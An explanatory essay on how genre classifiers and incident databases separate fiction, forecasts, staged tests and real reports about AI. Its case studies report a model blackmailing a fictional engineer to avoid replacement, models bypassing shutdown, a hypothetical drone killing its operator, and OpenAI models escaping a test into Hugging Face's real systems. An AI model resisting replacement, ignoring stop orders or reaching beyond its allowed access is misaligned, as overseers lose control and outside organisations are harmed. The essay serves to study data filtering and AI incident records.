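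The report on the laboratory test (page 2) is more likely to be misclassified. Its mentions of researchers and runs make it resemble the research papers that CORE classes as Informational description, a category for which "abstract" and "analysing" are among XLM-R's strongest predictors. The pretend office job might instead lead a classifier to label the page a story. The first error seems more likely, and a multi-label classifier may well label the page both Narrative and Informational description.

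The classifier should label the fan fiction (page 3) correctly because its subject is typical of fiction, which makes it a poor test case. A short story about a product launch at a present-day software company would show whether the classifier had learned what stories are like or only what they used to be about. The large gain from grammar for short stories is some reason for optimism.

If these predictions hold, a classifier would find most of the traditional robot stories but also label some true reports as fiction, so it would have high recall for fiction but reduced precision. A developer who then deleted "fiction about AI" would also delete part of the record of what AI systems have done.

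### A check on a sample of AI pages

Anyone with access to a labelled crawl can test this in a few days. The first step is to find pages about AI with search terms and draw a random sample. Two people then label the genre of each page from written definitions, without seeing the classifier's labels, and settle their disagreements. The last step is to count the classifier's hits and misses for each genre. The table shows invented results for 300 pages.

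| Label given by people | Classifier: news | Classifier: fiction | Classifier: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Fiction | 1 | 27 | 2 | 30 |
| Other | 13 | 6 | 131 | 150 |
| Total | 110 | 45 | 145 | 300 |

The classifier labels 254 pages correctly, an accuracy of 85%, and finds 27 of the 30 stories, a recall of 0.90. But 18 of the 45 pages it calls fiction are something else, 12 of them news reports, so its precision for fiction is 0.60. This weakness isn't visible in the accuracy figure. Wettig and colleagues usefully report the worst label next to the average. Their format classifier matched Llama's confident labels on 91.8% of pages overall but on only 80.5% for its weakest format.

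A random sample of 300 pages might contain only half a dozen stories, since Creative Writing makes up 1.9% of the text in WebOrganizer's corpus. Even with 30 stories, an observed recall of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.97. The sample may have to be much larger. Another option is to add pages that the classifier called fiction, but this improves the estimate of precision, not recall.

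A poor score on AI pages does not by itself show that the subject is the cause, because the classifier may do just as badly on everything in that crawl. Checking this takes a second sample from the same crawl, made up of pages on other subjects. A quicker test is to rewrite a misclassified page so that only the subject changes. For example, the freight company's AI agent could become a clerk who kept placing orders for forty minutes after his manager told him to stop. If the classifier labels the original page fiction and the rewritten one news, the AI subject caused the error.

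## The cues that mark fiction, conjecture and reporting

Genre classifiers learn cues from labelled pages, and some of those cues are topics. Some researchers instead start with a property of texts and look for the words that mark it. One such property is fictionality, meaning that a text presents invented events without claiming that they happened. Another is event factuality, meaning whether a text presents an event as having happened, as possible or as not having happened. A page also has evidence outside its prose, such as its web address.

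### Wording that marks fiction

Some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that fiction has no distinctive wording, since a novelist can use any sentence that a historian can. Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, tested this claim on several collections. A program sorted nouns and verbs into 40 broad classes, such as body nouns (eyes, head, hand) and verbs of communication (said, asked). A classifier then tried to tell fiction from non-fiction using only how often each class occurred in a text. This classifier can't learn that the word "robot" suggests fiction, although it could learn something similar about man-made objects as a group.

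The last column of the table is a floor calculated from the sizes of the collections. It is the F1 score for fiction that a program would get by calling every text fiction.

| Fiction | Non-fiction | F1 | F1 if everything is called fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books since 2001 | Books since 2001 | 0.973 | 0.86 |
| The same, first person only | Memoirs | 0.964 | 0.90 |
| The same, third person only | Biographies | 0.987 | 0.90 |
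| Fan fiction | Books since 2001 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| Fan fiction | True stories from Reddit | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Pages from library books | Pages from library books | 0.886 | 0.67 |

The two fan fiction scores are the least informative, though they look the most impressive. In the comparison with non-fiction books, fan fiction outnumbered the books by 16 to 1, so a classifier that always guessed fiction would already score high. In the comparison with Reddit, all the fiction came from one website and all the non-fiction from another, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the sites. The score for library pages is a better guide, because the two classes were equal in size and the classifier was given only one page at a time.

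Fiction since 2001 has more verbs of perception, verbs of contact and nouns for the body, while non-fiction has more dates and more mentions of groups of people, such as nations. Literary theorists have often treated access to a character's thoughts as the surest sign of fiction, but verbs of thinking and knowing were not among the five strongest features in any of the experiments. Counting those verbs probably doesn't capture that access, since "she knew he was lying" and "we know that prices rose" use the same verb, but only the first shows the reader somebody else's thoughts.

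The emphasis on bodies could be a problem for stories about AI, because software has no eyes or hands. The fan fiction about the ship's computer (page 3) has a captain who can frown and grip a chair, but a story told from the point of view of an agent on a server might have few body nouns and verbs of contact. A classifier of this kind might well label such a story non-fiction, though nobody seems to have tested this.

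Dialogue is an ambiguous cue. Underwood's *distant reading and the blurry edges of genre* (2014) describes models that sort the pages of 872,000 digitised library volumes mostly by word frequency. Past-tense verbs of speech, personal names and the word "the" were unusually common in fiction, while "is", "also" and "mr" were common in non-fiction. But past tense and reporting verbs were also among the strongest features for news in Laippala and colleagues' experiments on CORE. "Said" can help a classifier tell fiction from a technical treatise, or news from a recipe. The spokeswoman in the freight company report (page 1) could therefore push it towards either fiction or news, depending on what non-fiction it saw in training.

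Readers and classifiers need very little text to recognise typical fiction. Piper and Zhou fine-tuned BERT on short passages from recent books and got an F1 of 0.80 from one sentence and 0.90 from five. *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* (2010) compared samples of 50 to 400 words from modern novels and news stories by the American broadcaster NPR, and concluded that about a paragraph is enough. The 512-token limit of many genre classifiers therefore does not prevent them from recognising an ordinary short story.

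Predictability may be another cue. Underwood (2020) discusses an experiment in which a GPT model predicted the next sentence better in short stories people made up than in stories they recalled from their own lives. The researchers proposed that invention smooths a story into a familiar shape. This is plausible, but routine press releases are also very predictable.

### Fiction from another period or source

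Fiction classifiers can work well on text from a different period than their training data. Piper and Zhou trained one on library pages from 1825 to 1875 and tested it on later pages, up to 2000. Its accuracy was 0.903, about as good as the result for the whole library collection.

They also had GPT-4 write 200 short stories. They simply asked for a story in half the prompts, and in the other half for a made-up story with many historical dates, social groups instead of individual characters, and no descriptions of anyone's body. A classifier trained on single pages from recent books recognised 67.5% of the plain stories as fiction and none of the disguised ones. A classifier trained on folk tales recognised all the plain stories and 99.5% of the disguised ones.

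Piper and Zhou conclude from the second result that a story is still easy to detect when it tries to sound non-fictional, "given the right training data". That conclusion is too strong because the test contained only stories, so it measured recall and not precision. The folk tales were mostly short texts and the non-fiction paired with them was books, so the classifier may have tended to label any short, simple text fiction. A fair test would add 100 short news reports and count how many the classifier labelled fiction.

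Detectors of storytelling, as opposed to fiction, also lose accuracy on new sources. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of narrative in persuasive writing, tested its detectors on another project's dataset, where their F1 was 0.78, lower than on the study's own data. A detector from a third project also did worse on the *ARGUS* data than on its own data. Even a perfect storytelling detector would select some wrong pages for a developer who wants fiction, because it would include true stories such as the report on the freight company.

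Large language models can identify fiction without a list of features. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) used one to find requests for fiction among hundreds of thousands of logged chatbot conversations, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.94 against hand labels. This was easier than sorting web pages, because people who want a story from a chatbot generally ask for one. The prompt also defined fiction broadly, as anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts". By that definition, the thought experiment (page 4) and the dated scenario (page 5) are both fiction, so a developer who adopted it would merge fiction and speculation, two categories that this kind of sorting is supposed to separate.

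Some texts are hard for both models and people to classify as fiction or nonfiction. Underwood's models agreed with his research assistants about as often as the assistants agreed with each other, 93% to 94% of the time. Underwood himself could not classify about half of the volumes whose model classifications were least certain. One was an almanac from 1825 that mixed historical anecdote, urban legend and invention from page to page. He estimates that perhaps 10% of the volumes from 1700 to 1923 that a library could catalogue as fiction are similarly hard to classify. Word frequencies do not directly show whether events happened, so the models could only reproduce the boundary that human readers had drawn, including the places where it was unclear.

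### Hedges

Thought experiments have almost no characters, so the cues for fiction mostly don't apply. Words like "suppose" and "might" mark them instead. "Might" is a hedge, a word or phrase that writers use to signal that they can't or won't back up a statement with facts. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports on a contest in which 23 teams built programs to find hedges in biology papers and Wikipedia articles.

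Two linguists first marked the cues by hand. In the biology papers, these included auxiliaries such as "may" and "could", verbs such as "suggest" and "suppose", adverbs such as "possibly", and the conjunction "or". In the Wikipedia text, they marked what Wikipedia's editors call weasel words, phrases such as "some people claim" that give an impression of authority without a source. A sentence counted as uncertain if it had at least one cue and as factual otherwise.

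The highest F1 was 86.4% on the biology papers and 60.2% on Wikipedia, where the best program missed nearly half of the uncertain sentences. Biologists hedge in a few regular patterns, while weasel words are much more varied, and an essay about AI is probably closer to Wikipedia in this respect. These programs are from 2010 and current models would surely beat them, but detecting hedges more accurately doesn't change what a hedge can show about a text.

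A second task was to mark the scope of each hedge, meaning the part of the sentence it makes uncertain. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the thickening is a fact and only the cystitis is in doubt. The best F1 was 57.3%, under a rule that the program had to match both the cue and the exact boundaries of its scope.

### The factuality of single events

*From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) introduced FactBank, a collection of news texts annotated for event factuality. Annotators graded each event on two scales: certainty (certain, probable, possible or unknown) and polarity (whether the text presents the event as happening or not happening). For example, "Five U.N. inspection teams visited a total of nine other sites" presents the visit as certain and positive. The released version, *FactBank 1.0* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009), contains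 208 documents from newswires and broadcast news.

Annotators told the grades apart partly by adding "but it probably will" to a sentence. If the result was not contradictory, the sentence presented the event only as possibly not happening. "It may not change, but it most probably will" is fine, while "I think it's not going to change, but it probably will" is odd, so "I think" expresses a probability and "may" only a possibility.

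Cues can also change each other's meaning. If the Royal Family "continues to allow" fire inspections of its private quarters, inspections have taken place. If it "continues to refuse to allow" them, they have not, and if it "may refuse to allow" them, the reader can't tell. A program that looked only at the word next to "inspections" would treat all three the same.

FactBank also grades an event separately for each source. In Saurí and Pustejovsky's example, a news item reports that Slobodan Milosevic's son said his father had been murdered in detention. The murder is a fact according to the son, while the journalist takes no position. Likewise, if the report on the freight company reads "a spokeswoman said the agent had kept placing orders", the orders are a fact according to the spokeswoman, while the reporter takes no position.

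Ordinary readers are less careful to separate what a source said from what happened. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, recall that when crowdworkers re-annotated part of FactBank, they often marked events after "said" as facts where trained annotators had left open whether they happened. Later datasets relied heavily on crowdworkers. *Neural models of factuality* (2018) describes one with over 13,000 events, each rated from −3 (certainly did not happen) to 3 (certainly did). A model trained on such labels will probably treat whatever a spokeswoman says as fact.

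Jiang and de Marneffe also tested BERT on seven factuality datasets. It scored well on most of them by relying on wording that usually goes with one label, and failed where the context overrides the wording. In "Annabel could hardly believe that she had a daughter about to go to university", "could hardly believe" doesn't show by itself whether the daughter exists, but people judge that she does.

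Conjecture is rare in ordinary text. In the largest dataset, *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), about 94% of the 112,276 graded events were plain facts. A program that called every event a fact would have a macro F1 of only about 19% over the five grades. The best model tested, a fine-tuned version of BERT, reached 47.6% but found only 37.5% of the events that a text presented as possible. GPT-4 with step-by-step instructions found 59% of them in a smaller sample, but fewer than half of the events it called possible were presented that way. These models are old, so the comparison may look different today.

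### Combining sentences into a label for page 4

Hedge detectors grade sentences and FactBank grades events, but a developer filtering a crawl has to make decisions about whole pages. The table grades eight invented sentences from the thought experiment both ways. Each event grade is based on its sentence alone.

| Sentence | Hedge cue | Event grade | Status in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose an agent has the job of booking a hall. | Suppose | Possible | Imagined |
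| 2. It finds a hall and writes to the owner. | None | Fact | Imagined |
| 3. Its user then tells it to stop. | None | Fact | Imagined |
| 4. The agent might treat the order as one more obstacle. | Might | Possible | Imagined |
| 5. It writes to the owner again. | None | Fact | Imagined |
| 6. Software already books hotel rooms. | None | Fact | Claim about the world |
| 7. Developers train agents to finish their jobs. | None | Fact | Claim about the world |
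| 8. Companies should test what an agent does after an order to stop. | Should | Possible | Recommendation |

The simplest way to combine them is to extend the contest's rule from sentences to pages, so that one uncertain sentence makes the whole page speculative. This gives the right answer here, but it would give the same answer for almost everything. In the biology test papers, 790 of 5,003 sentences were uncertain, or 15.8%. If hedges fell at random, the chance that a passage of 20 sentences contained at least one would be

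$$1 - (1 - 0.158)^{20} \approx 0.97.$$

Real hedges cluster, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but the rule would still label most research articles as speculation.

A developer could use the share of uncertain sentences instead, perhaps with more weight on some sentences than others:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is uncertain and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, the thought experiment scores 3/8, or 0.375. A majority rule would therefore call it factual. A lower threshold of, say, 0.35 would catch it, but it would also catch the report on the laboratory test (page 2) if four of that report's ten sentences said what the result "may" mean or "suggests". That page would score 0.40, higher than the essay, although its main event took place.

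Giving the opening extra weight makes sense for news. In a preliminary check for *EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of events from newspaper reports, the main event appeared within the first five sentences in 97.3% of 74 reports. But doubling the weight of the essay's first five sentences barely changes its score, from 0.375 to 0.385 (5/13), because most of its opening is a short story told without hedges.

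Another approach is to grade only the page's main event. Li and colleagues list a dataset called DLEF-v2 that comes close to this, with one factuality label for each of its 9,180 documents. The approach works well for the report on the freight company, where the main event is the forty minutes of orders. In the thought experiment, the main event is presumably sentence 5, where the agent carries on after the order to stop, and that sentence, graded on its own, would be labeled a fact. The approach does even worse on the dated scenario, which can run for 3,000 words in the past tense without a hedge.

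Both failures occur because "suppose" in sentence 1 governs sentences 2 to 5, but the contest's guidelines end a verb's scope at its clause or sentence. A program could carry "suppose" forward, but it would have to recognise where the supposition ends, and the only sign in this essay is that sentence 6 moves from one agent to software in general. A program that carried "suppose" to the end of the paragraph would label two true statements about the world as imaginary.

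A language model that reads the whole page could probably do better. A developer could ask it to mark each sentence as a claim about the world, part of a supposition or a recommendation, and record the share of each. For these eight sentences, the correct answer is five suppositions, two claims and one recommendation. These shares are more useful than any single label because they let the developer decide whether to keep a page with two real claims. The model might still mislabel the scenario if the author never says the events are a forecast and the only clue is a future date.

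### Evidence outside the prose

Labels attached from outside a text, such as library catalogue tags, can miss much of the fiction in a collection. Underwood, in *How to find English-language fiction, poetry, and drama in HathiTrust*, reports that less than 40% of the English-language fiction from before 1923 in the HathiTrust digital library is tagged "fiction" in the catalogue field for it. Underwood, Kimutis and Witte, in *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, searched all of the catalogue data, including titles, for words such as "novel" and "short stories". This still missed more than half of the fiction from before 1900, and the gaps may be worse for obscure writers. They trained models on the texts to find the rest, and estimate that the models missed 9% to 14%.

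Some web pages have tags like those in a library catalogue. Writers who post on a fan fiction archive usually fill in fields for the series, characters and type of content, and they know their own work best. Fan fiction on forums and personal blogs has no such fields, so a developer who relied on tags would get a clean but incomplete collection, as with the library catalogue.

A page's web address shows which site it came from, and sometimes which section. This is strong evidence of genre for pages from a fan fiction archive but weaker evidence elsewhere, because newspaper sites also carry opinion columns and reviews, and the science journal *Nature* has published short science fiction for years. A byline identifies the author but is weak evidence of genre. A dateline, the place name that opens many agency reports, is typical of news. A disclaimer such as "this is a work of fiction" is the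 most direct evidence, but most stories don't carry one.

Some news about AI also appears in public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm in which AI systems played a part. A link from page 1 to an entry there would give a developer something to check, but the entry might rest on the same newspaper report and so add no independent evidence.

Much of this evidence disappears when a program extracts plain text from a page (see the table). Exactly what is lost depends on the program.

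| Evidence | After reduction to plain text |
|---|---|
| Web address | Absent from the text, but Common Crawl keeps it in a header beside the text |
| Publisher's hidden label, such as "news article" | Lost |
| Fan fiction tags | Survive if the program keeps the block above the story; a program that strips menus and lists may remove them |
| Byline | Often survives, sometimes as a bare name with no "by" |
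| Dateline | Survives, because it is part of the first sentence |
| Disclaimer | Survives if it is in the main text |
| Link to an incident record | The linked words survive and the destination is lost |
| Layout, such as short lines of verse | Depends on whether the program keeps line breaks |

Cues that the writer puts in the prose survive best. Cues from outside it, such as the site's address or a link's destination, mostly drop out or end up in a separate file. A language model in pretraining normally gets only the text, so it can receive a story from a fan fiction archive without any of the tags that told human visitors it was fiction.

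Developers can keep web addresses and use them to label pages in bulk, for example by treating everything from a fiction archive as fiction and everything from a news agency as news. This takes little effort and is mostly accurate for those sites, but a classifier trained on these labels might do little more than recognise the two sites.

### Why reporting style proves little

A writer can imitate each mark of a news report in a few words. A dateline is a place name and a dash, and an invented spokeswoman needs only a surname and a quoted sentence. Three instructions in a prompt were enough to get all of GPT-4's disguised stories past Piper and Zhou's classifier trained on recent books, and GPT-4 is no longer a strong model. People have also written convincing imitations without a model's help. *Madagascar, or Robert Drury's Journal* (1729) presents itself as a real person's travel journal,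 and readers long accepted it as one. According to Underwood, scholars have more recently argued that Daniel Defoe wrote it. It was the second hardest book for his models to classify.

Agreement among annotators doesn't show that they can tell true reports from false ones. Li and colleagues had two groups grade the same 100 documents, and the grades matched 96.1% of the time. But they had told the annotators to use only the text, without outside knowledge, so the annotators were agreeing on how each text presents its events. They would presumably have agreed just as well on a convincing hoax.

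Reporting style becomes a less reliable sign that an account is true as more invented accounts imitate it. Suppose a collection has 100 true reports of AI agents that ignored an order to stop and 100 invented accounts, 10 of which are written as news reports. A classifier that passes 90% of everything written as a report and rejects everything else would pass 90 true reports and 9 imitations, so 91% of what it passes would be true. If 90 of the invented accounts were written as news reports, it would pass 81 of them, and the true share would fall to 53%. The classifier's F1 for recognising news reports as a genre would be the same in both collections, because the imitations count as news reports. A developer would have to check whether a sample of the events happened to find out which collection it has.

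## Writing about AI that defeats the usual categories

The six sample pages are invented, but real pages about AI are at least as hard to label.

### The drone simulation that nobody ran

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone was assigned to destroy enemy missile sites but needed a human operator's approval to strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The society published a summary of the talk on its website. Slashdot's *Air Force Denies Running Simulation Where AI Drone 'Killed' Its Operator* notes that the section was headed "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer system that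 turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Several news outlets repeated the story. DroneDJ (2023), for example, described "a test simulated by the US Air Force". The Air Force then denied it, and a spokeswoman told Full Fact (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023) that it had been "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military, though he added that no experiment was needed to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force may have run, but once the only source had withdrawn the claim, no evidence for it remained.

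The first reports had the usual marks of news, including a named officer, a named event and quotations. CORE would label them News report, X-GENRE would use News, and WebOrganizer would use News Article. All three labels would still be right after Hamilton's correction. But the correction changed the story from something like sample page 2, a staged test, to something like page 4, a supposition in an argument, and the genre labels don't record that change.

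Even the first version claimed less than many readers thought. Channel 4 points out that nobody had suggested the operator or the tower existed in real life. A reader could therefore mistake a simulated death for a real one, and could also wrongly believe that the simulation had taken place.

Corrections did not remove the original story from the web. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline and an update at the top, but the first version remains below it. Vice rewrote its article, but the web address still contains the words "drone goes rogue kills human operator", so a developer who used addresses as evidence would pick up the withdrawn claim. A crawl that fetched one of these pages on 1 June 2023 may also hold a different text from a crawl a week later. If a training program splits long pages into pieces, PC Gamer's update can end up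 in a different piece from the story it corrects.

### Blackmail inside a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on its Claude Opus 4 model. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read its emails. According to HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), the emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had designed the test so that the model could only choose blackmail or accept replacement.

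Anthropic later ran similar tests on 16 models and found that at least some models from every developer behaved this way when nothing else would save them or their goals. It said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' admission that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

Journalists mostly explained all this in their articles, but their headlines varied. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) mentions the simulations. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* does not, although the article's first sentence mentions a controlled simulation. The Decoder's headline also put the blackmail in the past tense, as if there had been a victim. Many other web pages carry only such a headline, in a list of links to related articles, without the explanation.

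These articles are all News under X-GENRE and News Article under WebOrganizer. Anthropic's own account would be News (Org.) or Academic Writing. None of these labels shows that a single paragraph can mix real and invented events. The test took place and the model did write the threat, but the company, the engineer and the affair were made up, so there was nobody to receive the threat. The emails in the test are fiction in the form of office correspondence. If somebody posted them without the surrounding report, nothing would indicate to a classifier that the company didn't exist.

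### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped the test environment during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations. In one of the three, according to the AI Incident Database, a model that could not reach its fictional target broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

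A plain report of these events resembles the decades-old story in which a machine escapes the laboratory and its makers notice too late. Journalists used the same vocabulary. The Guardian wrote that an agent "went rogue", and a Washington Post headline described AI models "breaking out of their cages". The OECD titled one record in its AI incident monitor *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). Skynet therefore appears in coverage of both the 2023 simulation, which never took place, and the real 2026 break-in.

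A person would immediately label all of these reports as news. If a classifier labeled some of them as fiction because of topic shift, a developer who removed fiction about AI would lose reports of some of the best-documented events in the field.

Articles about the break-ins could also fairly carry the label of either sample page 1 or sample page 2, because each break-in began as a laboratory test and ended as a real incident. In the blackmail articles, the words "during an evaluation" signal that no one was harmed, but here they appear in accounts of real intrusions.

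### A dated forecast with two endings

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a real counterpart of sample page 5. It narrates the development of AI under dated headings, centers on an invented company, and splits into two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". They cannot both happen, so the whole text cannot be meant as a record of events. The introduction states the text's purpose: "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

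Even people who know AI 2027 well describe its form differently. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was "a scenario forecast", one of many possible futures, while his interviewer called it a report. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, credits the supplements on computing power, timelines and security with turning it from a "cool story" into a research-based contribution to debate.

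The label would probably depend on which part of the text a classifier received. The introduction reads like an essay, so a classifier that accepts only 512 tokens might label the page as opinion or information without reaching the story. If somebody reposted one chapter on a blog, the same classifier would probably choose Narrative or Prose/Lyrical. A forecast does not meet X-GENRE's definition of Prose/Lyrical, but nothing in a repost without the introduction would show that the text was a forecast.

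The dates in a forecast become less useful for identifying it as time passes. When *AI 2027* appeared, a heading for late 2026 showed that the chapter under it was a forecast. By October 2026 the narrative's first year is over, and to a model trained in 2030 every chapter will look like an account of past years. A program could compare the dates in the text with the publication date, but a crawl reliably records only the date it fetched the page, which may be years later.

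Some earlier forecasts also resemble later events. The Institute for Security and Technology presents the Hugging Face break-in as a case of predicted dangers becoming real. A correct forecast is still a prediction, because its author had no evidence of the event when writing it. If a developer reclassified successful forecasts as reports, a model trained on them would treat them as accounts of observed events.

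### Invented files, jokes and machine-written articles

Some fiction is written as an official document. The SCP Foundation is a website where volunteers write the imaginary files of a secret organisation that locks up dangerous objects. An entry typically has an item number, a class, a section on containment procedures and a description in flat, technical language. SCP-079, "Old AI", is about a home computer from 1978 that runs a hostile program with a lasting wish to escape.

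An entry like this has the form of an instruction or information page. In X-GENRE, Instruction and Information/Explanation would both be defensible labels for the text, while Prose/Lyrical would match its purpose. WebOrganizer's Creative Writing category fits the site as a whole, but its definition does not mention anything like a containment procedure. Anyone who knows the site will recognise the item number as a sign of fiction, but that knowledge comes from outside the text, and an imitation with a different numbering system would lack that sign.

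Satirical news is also hard to classify. In 2021 *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, published an article in which geologists recommended eating at least one small rock a day. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries repeated the recommendation as advice. Human readers can recognize the satire from the paper's name and the absurdity of the claim. But the text alone has the form of a health story, with experts and a recommendation, so a genre classifier could reasonably label it News.

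Machine-written articles raise a different problem, because there may be no author who intended either to invent or to report. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI, and ten of its 15 books did not exist. One was *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly a thriller by the novelist Andy Weir about an AI system that becomes conscious and secretly influences world events. The article presented a nonexistent novel about AI as real, but X-GENRE would put the list under Opinion/Argumentation because its form is a set of book recommendations.

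The errors can be much less obvious. Language models write the titles and summaries in the OECD's monitor, and the summary under the "Skynet Day" title dates the escape from OpenAI's test to 22 July 2026. This date cannot be right, because OpenAI had publicly acknowledged its models' role the day before. An earlier record of the event, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), gives 11 to 13 July. Both summaries are written as short news reports and carry the note "AI generated", which a program that extracts plain text may drop.

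### How two databases decide what counts as an incident

To check whether a page describes a real event, a developer might look for the event in a public record. The two obvious ones, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, work very differently.

The human editors who run the AI Incident Database distinguish a report (a source document such as an article or a court filing) from an incident (their own short account of one event, with all its reports attached). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) puts the total at over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 additions between May and July 2026, the last numbered 1618.

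Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help to cause what happened?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The guide normally excludes thought experiments, forecasts, model errors confined to testing, and clearly labelled satire that deceives nobody. Editors can file a danger that has not yet caused an event as an "issue". Under these rules, the corrected drone story and *AI 2027* are excluded, and the blackmail test is at most an issue. The Hugging Face break-in began as a test, but it is an incident because its effects went beyond the test.

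A near harm is an event that could readily have hurt someone if something outside the system had not prevented it. In the guide's example, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that is usually not a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked.

These questions test whether a source describes an incident, and editors need not establish that it took place. Atherton and McGregor write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", and they ask for words such as "reportedly" in titles where facts are in dispute. On 1 June 2023, the drone story had a specific event, an AI system with a causal role and a named colonel as its source. An editor would still have had to reject it on the fourth question for lack of harm, because the victim was simulated even in the colonel's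 version. The editor could have done so without doubting that the simulation took place. If later reporting undermines a record, the guide tells editors to revise, reclassify or remove it.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process. A news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Two language models, first GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o, classify the events that mention AI as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among the articles becomes the event's label. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles.

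The OECD monitor lists staged tests as hazards. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) covers the blackmail test and another experiment in which models bypassed shutdown commands. The classifying model's explanation is that no harm has occurred yet but that the behaviour could plausibly lead to some. Hazards also include real events. OECD's *U.S. Air Force Begins Ground Testing of AI-Powered YFQ-42A Stealth Combat Drone* (2025) is in the monitor because the aircraft might one day cause injuries, though the ground tests themselves are undisputed. A similar page, OECD's *Shield AI Demonstrates Autonomous Drone Swarm for Military Use* (2023), is labelled "Complementary Information" instead. A hazard label is therefore not firm evidence of whether an event took place, was staged or was only imagined.

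*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus among researchers, as of July 2025, on what an AI incident is. Its own working definition includes near misses, which would be hazards under the OECD's definitions.

### Matching sample pages 1 and 2 to the records

The freight company's forty minutes (page 1) easily meet the AI Incident Database's criteria for event, system and cause. Whether they meet the criterion for harm depends on what happened to the orders. If the company had to pay for goods it did not want, the event qualifies because of the financial loss. If a bank employee noticed the orders and blocked the payments, the event might count as a near harm, because the employee was outside the system. If the agent's own spending limit blocked the payments, the event would probably not count at all. The laboratory test (page 2) would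 be an issue at most.

The OECD's monitor would probably label page 1, about the real event, an incident if the event caused a loss and a hazard if it didn't. It would label page 2, about the staged event, a hazard. So the monitor separates the two pages only when the real event caused a loss.

Coverage is a bigger problem than definitions. The monitor only uses news outlets, and an agent that orders too many pallets is unlikely to make international news. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records is no evidence that nothing happened. Suppose a developer has 100 articles about real incidents and 100 about tests. Thirty of the first group match a database incident, and two of the second match one by mistake. These figures are invented, but the pattern is likely. Of the 32 articles with a match, 30 (94%) describe real incidents. Of the 168 without a match, 70 (42%) do. A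 match is strong evidence that an article is about a real incident, while the absence of one only lowers the probability from 50% to 42%.

Matching is also difficult. The simplest method compares web addresses, but the AI Incident Database holds only 12 reports on the Hugging Face break-in, a small fraction of what the press published. A program could instead match names, dates and descriptions, but the OECD's monitor often splits one event into several records. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to end up in a separate record. The Hugging Face break-in appears in at least seven records, from OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) on 21 July to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) on 6 September. The last combines the break-in with a separate event on a German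 website, and OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face* (2026) combines it with events at other companies.

A match by content shows only that a page mentions a recorded event. The opinion column (page 6) mentions the freight company, so it would match just as the news report does. A short story that used the Hugging Face break-in as its background would also match. The 12 reports in the AI Incident Database include company statements, newspaper articles and a commentary on the lessons of the incidents, so even a page the editors filed as a "report" need not be a news report. Incident records can help establish that an event took place, but the developer still needs a genre label to know what kind of page is discussing it.

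### Labelling form and claim separately

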